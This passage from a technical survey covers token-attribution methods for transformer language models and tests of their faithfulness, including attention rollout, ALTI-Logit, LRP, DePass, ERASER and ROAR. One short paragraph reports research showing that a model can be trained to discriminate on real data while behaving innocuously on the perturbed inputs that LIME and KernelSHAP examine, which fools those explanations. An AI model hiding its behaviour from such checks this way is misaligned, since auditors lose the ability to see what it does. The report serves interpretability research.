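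Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much its attention weights vary by chance. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for this class less surprising.

The third test gave the attention weights to a different model, a small network that sees each word without its context. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help it. The fourth trained a whole new BiLSTM to copy the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible, with the loss

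$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

TVD measures the distance between the two models' predictions, KL measures the distance between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the KL term counts. This adversary learned one set of parameters for all texts, so its attention weights came from a real model. The table shows the F1 score of the small context-free network with each kind of attention weights.

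| Weights given to the context-free network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights beat those the small network learned itself on all four tasks, and the adversary's weights were much worse on three. So ordinary training does give attention weights some information about which words matter. But Wiegreffe and Pinter also found an adversarial model for each of the four tasks with clearly different attention and an F1 score as good as the original's, though the differences were less extreme than those found for each text separately. They advised caution about looking to attention for the "one true, faithful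 interpretation" of a prediction, but thought attention could still serve as a plausible explanation.

The two sides therefore disagreed less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that attention weights in recurrent classifiers agree poorly with other scores and don't determine the prediction, while Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights are not arbitrary. Neither result carries over directly to transformers, which have many attention heads (144 across 12 layers in BERT-base) and mix information between positions at every layer.

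### The size of what attention moves

Even within one head, a weight is only half of the story. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote the output of a head at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j} \, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O,$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector at position $j$ after the head's output matrix. What position $j$ adds is the product $\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)$. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08. A weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4, five times as much. They proposed using the length $\|\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)\|$ instead of the weight.

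This explained an earlier finding that many BERT heads put very large weights on the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, but that changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. On 992 passages from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the separator's weight and the length of its vector. Large weights tended to coincide with short vectors, so little information moved. Attention seems to go to the separator when a head has nothing to add. BERT's vectors were also shorter for common words, while its attention weights showed no relation to word frequency.

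Researchers can check attribution scores in translation models against word pairs marked by people. Kobayashi and colleagues did this for a German-to-English transformer, pairing each English word with the German word that had the highest score. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with raw weights and 25.0% with vector lengths. Two older programs built to match words between languages had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

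However, a vector's length does not show whether the vector raises the logit of "Austin", lowers it, or affects only some unrelated property. The analysis also covers only one attention layer, whose input vectors already mix information from several tokens.

### Multiplying weights across layers

Attention rollout deals with the mixing. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, treated each attention weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. A transformer also keeps each position's old vector and adds to it, so they averaged the attention matrix $A_\ell$ of layer $\ell$ (itself an average over heads) with the identity matrix and multiplied the results:

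$$\hat{A}_\ell = 0.5\,A_\ell + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1.$$

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains that this is the same as multiplying the weights along each path from an input token to a later position and adding up the products.

Suppose a left-to-right model processes two tokens, and in each layer the second position puts a weight of 0.6 on the first and 0.4 on itself. Averaging these weights with the identity matrix gives 0.3 and 0.7. Over two layers, information from the first token can reach the second position by two routes. Moving in the first layer and remaining there in the second contributes $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, while moving only in the second layer contributes 0.3. The first token's total is 0.51, and the second token's is $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$.

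Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. A second method, attention flow, treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could flow through them. It reached 0.70 and did better than rollout in the middle layers, but it is much slower. On a sentiment model based on BERT, all three methods had correlations of 0.14 or less with gradients.

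*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) pointed out that this evaluation compared rollout and flow only with raw attention, and only against importance measures from the same network. Its method combined attention with gradients and relevance scores to produce a separate heat map for each class. Rollout can't do this because it never uses the target. Its scores for the Dallas prompt are the same whether they are meant to explain why the model predicted "Austin" or why it didn't predict "Houston".

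Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout favours early tokens in left-to-right models, because every later position can attend to them and they can attend to almost nothing else. In the two-token example, the first token's share grows to 98.6% after 12 layers, although no single layer gives it more than 60% of the attention. Abnar and Zuidema recommended correcting for the number of positions available to each token.

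### ALTI-Logit

Decomposition methods start from the target and divide it up. ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, designed for left-to-right models, builds on the fact that the final vector is a sum. Multiplying this sum by $u_w$, the column of the output matrix that belongs to token $w$, turns it into a sum of contributions to the logit:

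$$\mathrm{logit}_w = x_0 \cdot u_w + \sum_\ell \mathrm{Attn}_\ell \cdot u_w + \sum_\ell \mathrm{MLP}_\ell \cdot u_w.$$

Here $x_0$ is the embedding at the last position, and the other terms are what the attention and MLP layers add there. The method then takes three steps:

1. Split each attention term by position, much as Kobayashi and colleagues did. This gives the number of logits that every earlier position adds in that layer.
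2. Estimate what each position's vector consisted of when it entered the layer. ALTI, the method of *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, does this by multiplying matrices across layers as rollout does, but bases the proportions on the transformed vectors instead of on attention weights alone.
3. Pass each position's logits on to the input tokens in those proportions, and add up the layers.

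In an example from the paper, the second position adds 10 logits to the prediction "time" and the third adds 4. The token "upon" makes up half of the second position's vector and a quarter of the third's, so it gets $10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$ logits.

The same sum works for the difference between two logits. In one sentence where GPT-2 Small was choosing between "has" and "have", ALTI-Logit attributed the choice to "report", the noun that the verb has to agree with. Two gradient methods and leave-one-out did not, and their results differed from one another. Across several sets of grammar tests, ALTI-Logit ranked the decisive words higher than those methods did. Ferrando and colleagues also tried skipping the second step, the estimate of mixing, so that each position stood for its own token. This worked about equally well except when the decisive word was far from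 the verb, where including the estimate gave better results.

ALTI-Logit holds the attention weights constant, along with the scaling factor in each normalisation step (normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size). It doesn't assign the MLP layers' contributions to the logit to any token, but keeps them as separate terms, one per layer. If an MLP layer at "is" used information about Texas and capitals to raise the logit of "Austin", that increase would not appear in the score of "Dallas", however much it depended on "Dallas".

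### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works in the other direction and does go through the MLP layers. It starts with the logit, treats it as a quantity of "relevance", and passes it back one layer at a time until it reaches the tokens. The total is meant to stay the same at every layer. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, describe the version that works well for text, which uses the epsilon rule. If input $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, and the contributions plus a constant bias add up to $z_j$, then

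$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j.$$

Suppose a neuron has no bias and two inputs that contribute 3 and −1, which sum to 2. If a relevance of 4 arrives at the neuron and $\epsilon$ is negligible, the first input gets $\tfrac{3}{2} \times 4 = 6$ and the second gets $-\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 = -2$. The total is still 4. The second input has negative relevance because it lowered the neuron's output.

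The small number $\epsilon$ matters when contributions nearly cancel. If they were 3 and −2.99, the sum would be 0.01, and without $\epsilon$ the same relevance of 4 would split into 1,200 and −1,196. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ the scores shrink to about 109 and −109, which are still large, but they now add up to only 0.36 instead of 4. Biases also absorb some relevance, so in practice the token scores don't sum exactly to the logit.

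An activation function acts on one number at a time, so its input receives all of the output's relevance. The original rules didn't cover two other operations in transformers, the normalisation step and the product of attention weights and value vectors. Ali and colleagues proposed rules for both in 2022. As Arras and colleagues explain, these rules treat the attention weights and the normalisation's scaling factor as constants. All the relevance of the product therefore goes to the value vectors and none to the weights.

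That is convenient, but attention weights also depend on the input. Suppose a head at "is" attends to "Dallas" only because "capital" appeared earlier in the prompt. Then "capital" determines where the head gets its information, but the 2022 rules assign it no credit for this.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, propagates relevance through the attention weights instead of holding them constant. It splits the relevance of each product of a weight and a value equally between the two. The weight's half goes back through the softmax to the queries and keys, then to the tokens that influenced them. For the softmax step, AttnLRP uses gradient times input, which doesn't conserve relevance exactly because a softmax gives non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero.

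The halving corrects for gradient times input counting each product twice. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the result is 2, but gradient times input gives the full 2 to both the weight and the value. Giving each factor 1 restores the total. Arras and colleagues showed that this can be done without special software. A program can write the product as two equal halves and treat one of them as a constant when computing gradients. The model's output stays the same, and ordinary gradient times input then gives the AttnLRP scores. This ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the earlier AttnLRP software.

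### Splitting the forward pass

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tracks each input token's contribution during the model's forward pass. At the start, each position's vector is attributed entirely to its own token. The method then stores every vector as a sum of parts, one per input token, and passes the parts through the layers in parallel.

With attention weights and normalisation factors held constant, attention acts on each part separately and the results add up correctly. The MLP layers are harder because a neuron's activation is a nonlinear function of the whole vector. DePass runs the original model first, keeps each neuron's actual activation, and divides the neuron's output among the tokens. If $a_m$ is what token $m$'s part contributes to the neuron's input, the token's share is

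$$\frac{e^{a_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{a_{m'}}}.$$

The last layer's parts, multiplied by the output matrix, give token scores that add up to the logit exactly.

DePass's shares add up exactly to the neuron's output, but that does not make the division correct. For contributions of 3 and −1, its formula gives shares of 98% and 2%, so even a token with a negative contribution gets a small positive share. LRP would give 150% and −50%. Those shares also add up to the total, and no property of the model determines which rule is right.

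The methods make different simplifications:

| Method | Attention weights | Normalisation | MLP layers | What adds up to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | takes them as proportions of information | ignores it | ignores them | nothing, since the scores add up to one for any output |
| ALTI-Logit | constant | constant scaling | doesn't trace their output to tokens | token scores plus one term per MLP layer |
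| LRP, 2022 rules | constant | constant scaling | traces relevance through them | token scores, apart from biases and $\epsilon$ |
| AttnLRP | gives them half the relevance | constant scaling | traces relevance through them | token scores, apart from biases, $\epsilon$ and softmax |
| DePass | constant | constant scaling | keeps activations constant and divides each neuron's output | token scores |

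A method that holds attention weights constant describes how the model produced the logit on this prompt. Its score for "Dallas" need not match the effect of deleting the word, because deletion also changes the attention weights among the remaining words.

Hong and colleagues nevertheless used deletion to test DePass, on Llama-2-13B with two sets of prompts, one about facts and one about who receives an object in a short story. Masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered the probability of the correct answer more than masking those chosen by gradient methods or by attention methods, including rollout. When they kept only the top tokens, the methods performed about equally, with the attention-based ones slightly ahead. The comparison did not include LRP, AttnLRP or ALTI-Logit.

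DePass can also explain values inside the model. Hong and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations to detect false information, then used DePass to find the prompt tokens responsible for the classifier's output. Adding false statements to factual questions cut Llama-2-7B's accuracy on one dataset from 57.5% to 10.2%. Masking the tokens that DePass identified raised it to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier method that scores each token by the activation at its own position. Across six models and two datasets, DePass did better than the earlier method in ten of twelve cases.

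### A benchmark with a known answer

Arras and colleagues report that ALTI-Logit, LRP with the 2022 rules, and AttnLRP had each performed best in earlier evaluations, but that nobody had compared ALTI-Logit with either kind of LRP. They made that comparison on a grammar task. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should be singular to agree with "key", so a good explanation of why the model prefers "is" to "are" should highlight "key" and not "cabinets".

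They assembled 29,000 natural sentences in which a parser had identified the subject of the verb. They attributed the gap between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms to the input tokens, and evaluated only the sentences that the model got right. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
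|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| LRP, 2022 rules | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gradient size | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

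ALTI-Logit was best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama, both by wide margins. ALTI-Logit has no version for BERT. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain the reversal, since the two model families have largely the same components. Plain gradient size tied with AttnLRP on BERT-base but was barely better than chance on Llama. A ranking of methods on one model family is therefore a poor guide to another, and AttnLRP's good results on Llama don't guarantee good results on the larger models of 2026. Lapuschkin and Samek, who co-wrote the benchmark, had also worked on AttnLRP, although the GPT-2 results hardly favour it.

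The results depended heavily on how the methods were scored. Ferrando and colleagues had used similar data but took the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, even when the verb belonged to a different one. They reported about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 Small, using a measure based on the rank of the correct word. Arras and colleagues used the correct subjects and found 0.81. They also tried a measure that expects positive scores on the subject and zero or negative scores everywhere else. Almost every method did worse than random on it, and they concluded that the measure was unsuitable.

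The benchmark is based on the assumption that when a model picks the right verb form, it does so because of the subject. This is usually reasonable, but other words can also show whether the verb should be singular or plural. Ferrando and colleagues dropped some of their test sentences because of words like "many" in "Many people have", which shows that the verb is plural just as well as "people" does.

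### Where the attention dispute stands

Some researchers still extract token scores from attention alone. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) replaced fixed rules such as rollout with ExpNet, a small network that learns to compute token scores from the attention weights. BERT classifies a text from the vector at a special first token. For each word, ExpNet takes the attention from the special token to the word and from the word to the special token in each of the 12 heads of BERT's last layer, which gives 24 numbers. From these it estimates the probability that a person would mark the word as a reason for the label.

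Mihaila trained ExpNet on two of three tasks and tested it on the third. People marked the training data for hate speech, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked it for film reviews and grammar. People marked all the test sets. ExpNet's F1 score on hate speech was 0.473, compared with 0.396 for the best of 13 other methods. The scores were 0.398 and 0.350 on film reviews, and 0.468 and 0.356 on grammar.

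These figures measure plausibility, since nothing in ExpNet's training rewards it for finding the words that BERT used. Mihaila argues that human agreement is the sounder standard because deleting words creates unnatural texts and models can compensate for missing words. Deletion tests do have these weaknesses, but that doesn't address Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that human judgements can't establish faithfulness.

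*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the 2019 debate relied mainly on experiments and that neither has definitive theoretical support. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal arguments against using attention weights as explanations are incorrect. They isolate the part of the attention matrices that affects the result, which they call efficient attention. They report that, in tasks that depend on context, efficient attention provides minimally necessary and sufficient conditions for the model's output.

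Whether attention is explanation remains an open question, partly because people still mean different things by "explanation". The case against using raw weights as token scores is clearer. A weight measures how strongly one head drew on one position in one layer, but not which tokens had shaped the vector there, how large that vector was, or whether it pushed the model towards "Austin" or away from it. Decomposition methods combine the attention weights with the value vectors and the output matrix to fill in this missing information.

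## Testing whether the scores are right, 2018 to 2026

Researchers have no known correct score for a token such as "Dallas" to compare against. In the subject-verb agreement benchmark, grammar supplies the right answer, but most prompts have no such rule. Researchers therefore usually test token scores indirectly, by changing the text, the training data or the model and checking whether the outcome fits the scores.

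### Removing the highest-scoring tokens

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two tests that are still in wide use. ERASER is a collection of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Both tests start from the probability that a model gives its predicted label. Comprehensiveness is the fall in that probability when the tester deletes the highest-scoring tokens, and sufficiency is the fall when the tester deletes everything else:

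$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

Here $m$ is the probability of the predicted label, $x$ is the full text and $r$ is the set of highest-scoring tokens. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.3 without the top tokens and 0.8 with only those tokens. Comprehensiveness is $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$ and sufficiency is $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$. Both results are good, because a faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

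A method can do well on one test and badly on the other. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant" and the method highlights only "superb", the probability may stay at 0.9 whether the model sees only that word or everything except that word. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are then both 0, which is a good score for sufficiency but a poor one for comprehensiveness.

To avoid depending on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues repeated the tests with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the results. They also tested random scores, because deleting half of a text can change a prediction whichever half it is. These are the results for film reviews, using a classifier built on BERT:

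| Source of scores | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention matched the human markings best, but LIME did better on both tests of faithfulness, though only slightly on sufficiency. On another dataset, about whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a sufficiency of 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for random scores. LIME may have had an advantage on these tests because it computes its scores by deleting words, and the tests delete words too. DeYoung and colleagues didn't claim their measures were the best, and said how to measure faithfulness was an open question.

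Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses the size of the scores as well as their order. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines it as

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\phi$ holds the scores and $I$ is a randomly chosen change to the input. For deletions, $I^\top \phi$ is the total score of the deleted words, and the rest is the actual change in the output. The measure is therefore the average squared error when someone uses the scores to predict the effect of a deletion.

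The scores for the words in "not good" depend heavily on which deletions are used. The leave-one-out scores were −3 for "not" and −0.8 for "good", while the Shapley values were −1.6 and 0.6.

| Deletions in the test | Infidelity of leave-one-out | Infidelity of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| "not" or "good" | 0 | 1.96 |
| "not", "good" or both | 2.61 | 1.31 |

Leave-one-out gets a perfect score on the first test but does worse than Shapley values on the second. Because the words interact, no pair of scores has zero infidelity on the second test. The lowest possible infidelity is 0.87, from scores of about −2.07 and 0.13.

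These tests remain standard for large models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and measured the probability of the correct next token. It then repeated the test, zeroing all the other tokens instead. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applied comprehensiveness, sufficiency, infidelity and deletion curves to six language models, but it charts results for only seven prompts.

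### Unnatural inputs and retraining

Deletion tests have the same weakness as scores based on deletion. Removing words often makes the text ungrammatical, so the prediction may change no matter which words are removed.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* addresses this worry by defining faithfulness with two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement requires the scores to predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance. Validity requires the interventions to give the model inputs of a kind it can handle, which for masking means that its training included masked text. According to the paper, gradient methods fail agreement because they measure the effects of tiny changes while people ask about large ones, and perturbation methods fail validity.

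Unnatural inputs also let people hide what a model does. LIME and KernelSHAP test a model on altered copies of an input, which look unlike real data. Slack and colleagues showed that someone can train a model to discriminate on real data but behave differently on these copies, so that both methods produce harmless-looking explanations of it.

One answer is to retrain. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR, short for "RemOve And Retrain", which has four steps:

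1. Rank the inputs of every example by their scores.
2. Remove the same share from each example, starting at the top.
3. Train a new model on the altered data and measure its accuracy.
4. Compare this with the accuracy after removing the same share at random.

Because the new model has learned from altered examples, a fall in accuracy can no longer be explained by the model being unfamiliar with them. In a check on artificial data, accuracy after retraining stayed level until 75% of the inputs had been removed, the point at which removal reached the first informative ones. The procedure takes a lot of computation because it trains five models for every method and every level of removal.

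ROAR has trouble with redundant tokens. If many reviews contain both "superb" and "brilliant" and the tester removes only "superb", the new model can learn the label from "brilliant", and accuracy may not fall. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with Recursive ROAR, which masks some tokens, retrains the model, and computes new scores before masking more. Once "superb" is gone, the retrained model relies on "brilliant", so a faithful method should give "brilliant" a high score in the next round.

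Madsen and colleagues tested four kinds of scores on eight datasets, using both a recurrent network with attention and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. Which scores were faithful depended on both the model and the task. They point out that this contradicts earlier work on images and on attention, which had drawn more general conclusions.

A good ROAR result may also have little to do with the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished heat maps without using the model or the data. This can't add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR results. They attributed the improvement to blurring, because blurrier maps tended to do better. Their experiments used three image datasets, and text has no exact equivalent of blur, but the reasoning isn't specific to images.

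A more basic problem is that ROAR tests new models, while the user wants to know about the original one. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this by including masked text when it trains a model for a task. The tester can then mask that model's input in steps, for instance 10% at a time, recalculating the scores at each step and checking that the masked text still resembles the training data. The scores count as faithful only if masking tokens according to their scores hurts the model's performance more than masking them at random. This answers the objection about unnatural inputs without retraining, but only for models trained this way, which excludes most chatbots.

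### Planted shortcuts

Another approach is to create a case where the tester already knows which tokens matter to the model. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) set out a protocol for doing this with text classifiers. The tester adds a shortcut to the training data, such as a rare word that appears only in positive reviews, and trains a model on that data. The tester then checks that the model uses the shortcut, for example by adding the word to negative reviews and seeing whether the predicted label flips. If the model does use it, a faithful attribution method should rank the word at or near the top.

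The paper applied the protocol to many configurations of the four most popular scoring methods. Some configurations that earlier researchers had dismissed were better at finding the shortcuts than the ones they had recommended. Advice on details such as the baseline may therefore hold only for the test it came from.

Tests with planted shortcuts don't depend on human opinion, and they resemble a real use of token scores, which is finding out that a classifier relies on something it shouldn't. But a single decisive word is easy to find, and a method that finds it may still fail when the prediction depends on a combination of words, as with "Dallas" and "capital". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly lists as the protocol's main limitation that the planted shortcut must match the kind of fault the user is looking for.

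### Soft masking and a flaw in it

In 2024 Zhao and Shan proposed versions of the two ERASER tests that treat each score as a probability instead of cutting the ranking at some point. They are called Soft-NS (for sufficiency) and Soft-NC (for comprehensiveness). *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) describes the procedure. In Soft-NS, a token with a score of 0.7 keeps its embedding in about 70% of the altered copies, and zeros replace the embedding in the rest. In Soft-NC, the same token keeps its embedding in only about 30% of the copies.

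The tests compare the model's probabilities for the next token before and after each change. The measure is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. With $\Delta_0$ for the distance when all embeddings are zero, the results are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}.$$

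Suppose $\Delta_0$ is 0.8. If keeping the important tokens gives a distance of 0.2, Soft-NS is $(0.8 - 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75$. If removing them gives a distance of 0.4, Soft-NC is 0.5. Higher scores are better on both measures.

Huang and Chan noticed that the average score determines how much text survives. In a text of 100 words, scores that average 0.8 keep about 80 words, and scores that average 0.2 keep about 20. A method can therefore do well on Soft-NS merely by giving high scores to everything. This is what happened with Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews:

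| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Gradient size | 21 | 0.087 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat every method except Huang and Chan's own, Grad-ELLM, but they had no such advantage on Soft-NC.

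Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

Suppose one method gives two words scores of 0.75 and 0.25, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.6. For a target of 0.5, the first method needs no change. The second needs $\alpha \approx 2.72$, which changes its scores to 0.75 and 0.25. The two methods rank the words the same way and get the same result after the correction. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve, which they call π-Soft-NS or π-Soft-NC.

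Grad-ELLM combines attention with gradients. For each layer, it multiplies a token's value vector by an attention-based weight $\lambda_i$ and by the gradient $w$ of the next token's logit with respect to the attention output:

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c \, \lambda_i \, v_{ic}\Big).$$

The gradient shows whether the vector raises or lowers the logit, and the ReLU keeps only the contributions that raise it. Grad-ELLM rescales the matches between queries and keys to run from 0 to 1 instead of using the usual softmax weights, because softmax puts nearly all the weight on a few tokens. It then adds up the scores from a chosen number of layers.

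The table gives averages over three classification and two text-generation datasets, for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. ReAGent, another method by Zhao and Shan, replaces tokens with plausible alternatives from a second model.

| Method | π-Soft-NC, Llama | π-Soft-NC, Mistral | π-Soft-NS, Llama | π-Soft-NS, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.520 | 0.487 | 0.454 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.517 | 0.505 | 0.460 |
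| Gradient times input | 0.878 | 0.493 | 0.504 | 0.467 |
| Gradient size | 0.878 | 0.490 | 0.500 | 0.467 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.864 | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.458 |
| Attention | 0.768 | 0.507 | 0.493 | 0.461 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.766 | 0.516 | 0.495 | 0.463 |
| ReAGent | 0.761 | 0.502 | 0.459 | 0.419 |
| Random scores | 0.779 | 0.499 | 0.427 | 0.365 |

The correction clearly worked for sufficiency, where random scores fell from second place to last. It worked less well for comprehensiveness, where random scores still beat three methods on Llama. Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above about a half. Huang and Chan don't know whether models need that much context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

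The evidence for Grad-ELLM is weaker than its first-place rankings suggest. Its lead on Mistral is 0.003. On Llama, its lead comes from one question-answering dataset, BoolQ, where values went above 2 because removing some tokens disturbed the output more than blanking the whole text. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average would be about 0.55, slightly below the averages for Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers for Grad-ELLM separately for each model and dataset, using the same measures they reported, while most of the other methods ran with default settings.

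The second version of the test keeps the attention weights from the original text, as ALTI-Logit and DePass do when they compute scores. Grad-ELLM then drops to seventh of nine on Llama for π-Soft-NC, though it stays first on Mistral. It takes 0.32 seconds per film review on Llama, compared with 6.45 for Integrated Gradients and 45.2 for Value Zeroing.

Soft masking doesn't fully answer the objection that led to it. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered copies, with some embeddings set to zero, are still unlike real text.

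### Tests on randomised models

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks that need no deletions. One is to replace the model's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer or all at once. The other is to train a model on data with shuffled labels. An explanation of what the model has learned should change a great deal in both cases.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that some popular image methods failed these checks. Guided backpropagation, which alters the rule for passing gradients back through the network, failed both, and deconvolution, a similar method, failed the first. Their heat maps could look convincing even though they hardly depended on what the model had learned. Gradient size, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients passed both checks. The survey lists no such result for LIME or KernelSHAP.

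Passing this test is necessary for a good explanation but far from sufficient, because a method can respond to every change in the weights and still score the wrong tokens. According to the survey, a result also applies only to the implementation, architecture and dataset tested, so a pass on an image classifier doesn't show that the same formula would pass on Llama.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that token attribution, probes and other methods can find plausible explanations even in untrained networks. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

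Its remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and see how often they do as well as the real one. If $B$ is the number of copies, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{copies that score at least as high as the real model}\}}{B + 1}.$$

The smallest possible p-value with only 20 copies is $1/21$, or about 0.048, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold.

The paper applied this test to probes rather than token scores. It trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT and of 100 randomised copies. Probes on every layer of the real model easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. When the probes were trained to identify parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better. The comparison measures how much a trained model adds, so the other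 layers may still hold part-of-speech information. Much of that information is present in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

A token-attribution heat map of an untrained network can be correct, because the network still reacts to its input and the scores can describe those reactions. It becomes a problem when it highlights "superb" and "brilliant" and a reader concludes that the network has learned about sentiment. For attribution, the paper suggests measuring how well the scores predict the effects of real interventions, and comparing the result with that for randomised networks.

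The paper argues against relying on better methods without statistics, because many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on the size of probes, are themselves statistical. It also argues that several incompatible explanations can fit the same observations equally well, a deeper problem that no significance test removes. This problem affects circuits too.

### When methods disagree

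Krishna and colleagues (2022) compared six attribution methods on four tasks and called the methods' conflicting results "the disagreement problem". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction.

According to the survey, many of these methods measure different things, so agreement would be surprising. For example, leave-one-out and Shapley values give opposite signs to "good" in "not good". The survey recommends first checking that two methods explain the same output and score the same units, then comparing their baselines and how they fill gaps, and then measuring each method's approximation error. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as real disagreement.

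That defends the formulas well but doesn't much help a user who sees one heat map and doesn't know which question it answers. The tests don't settle the matter either. Tomsett and colleagues, cited in the survey, showed that popular measures of faithfulness correlate only weakly, and that the method ranked highest by one measure is often ranked lowest by another.

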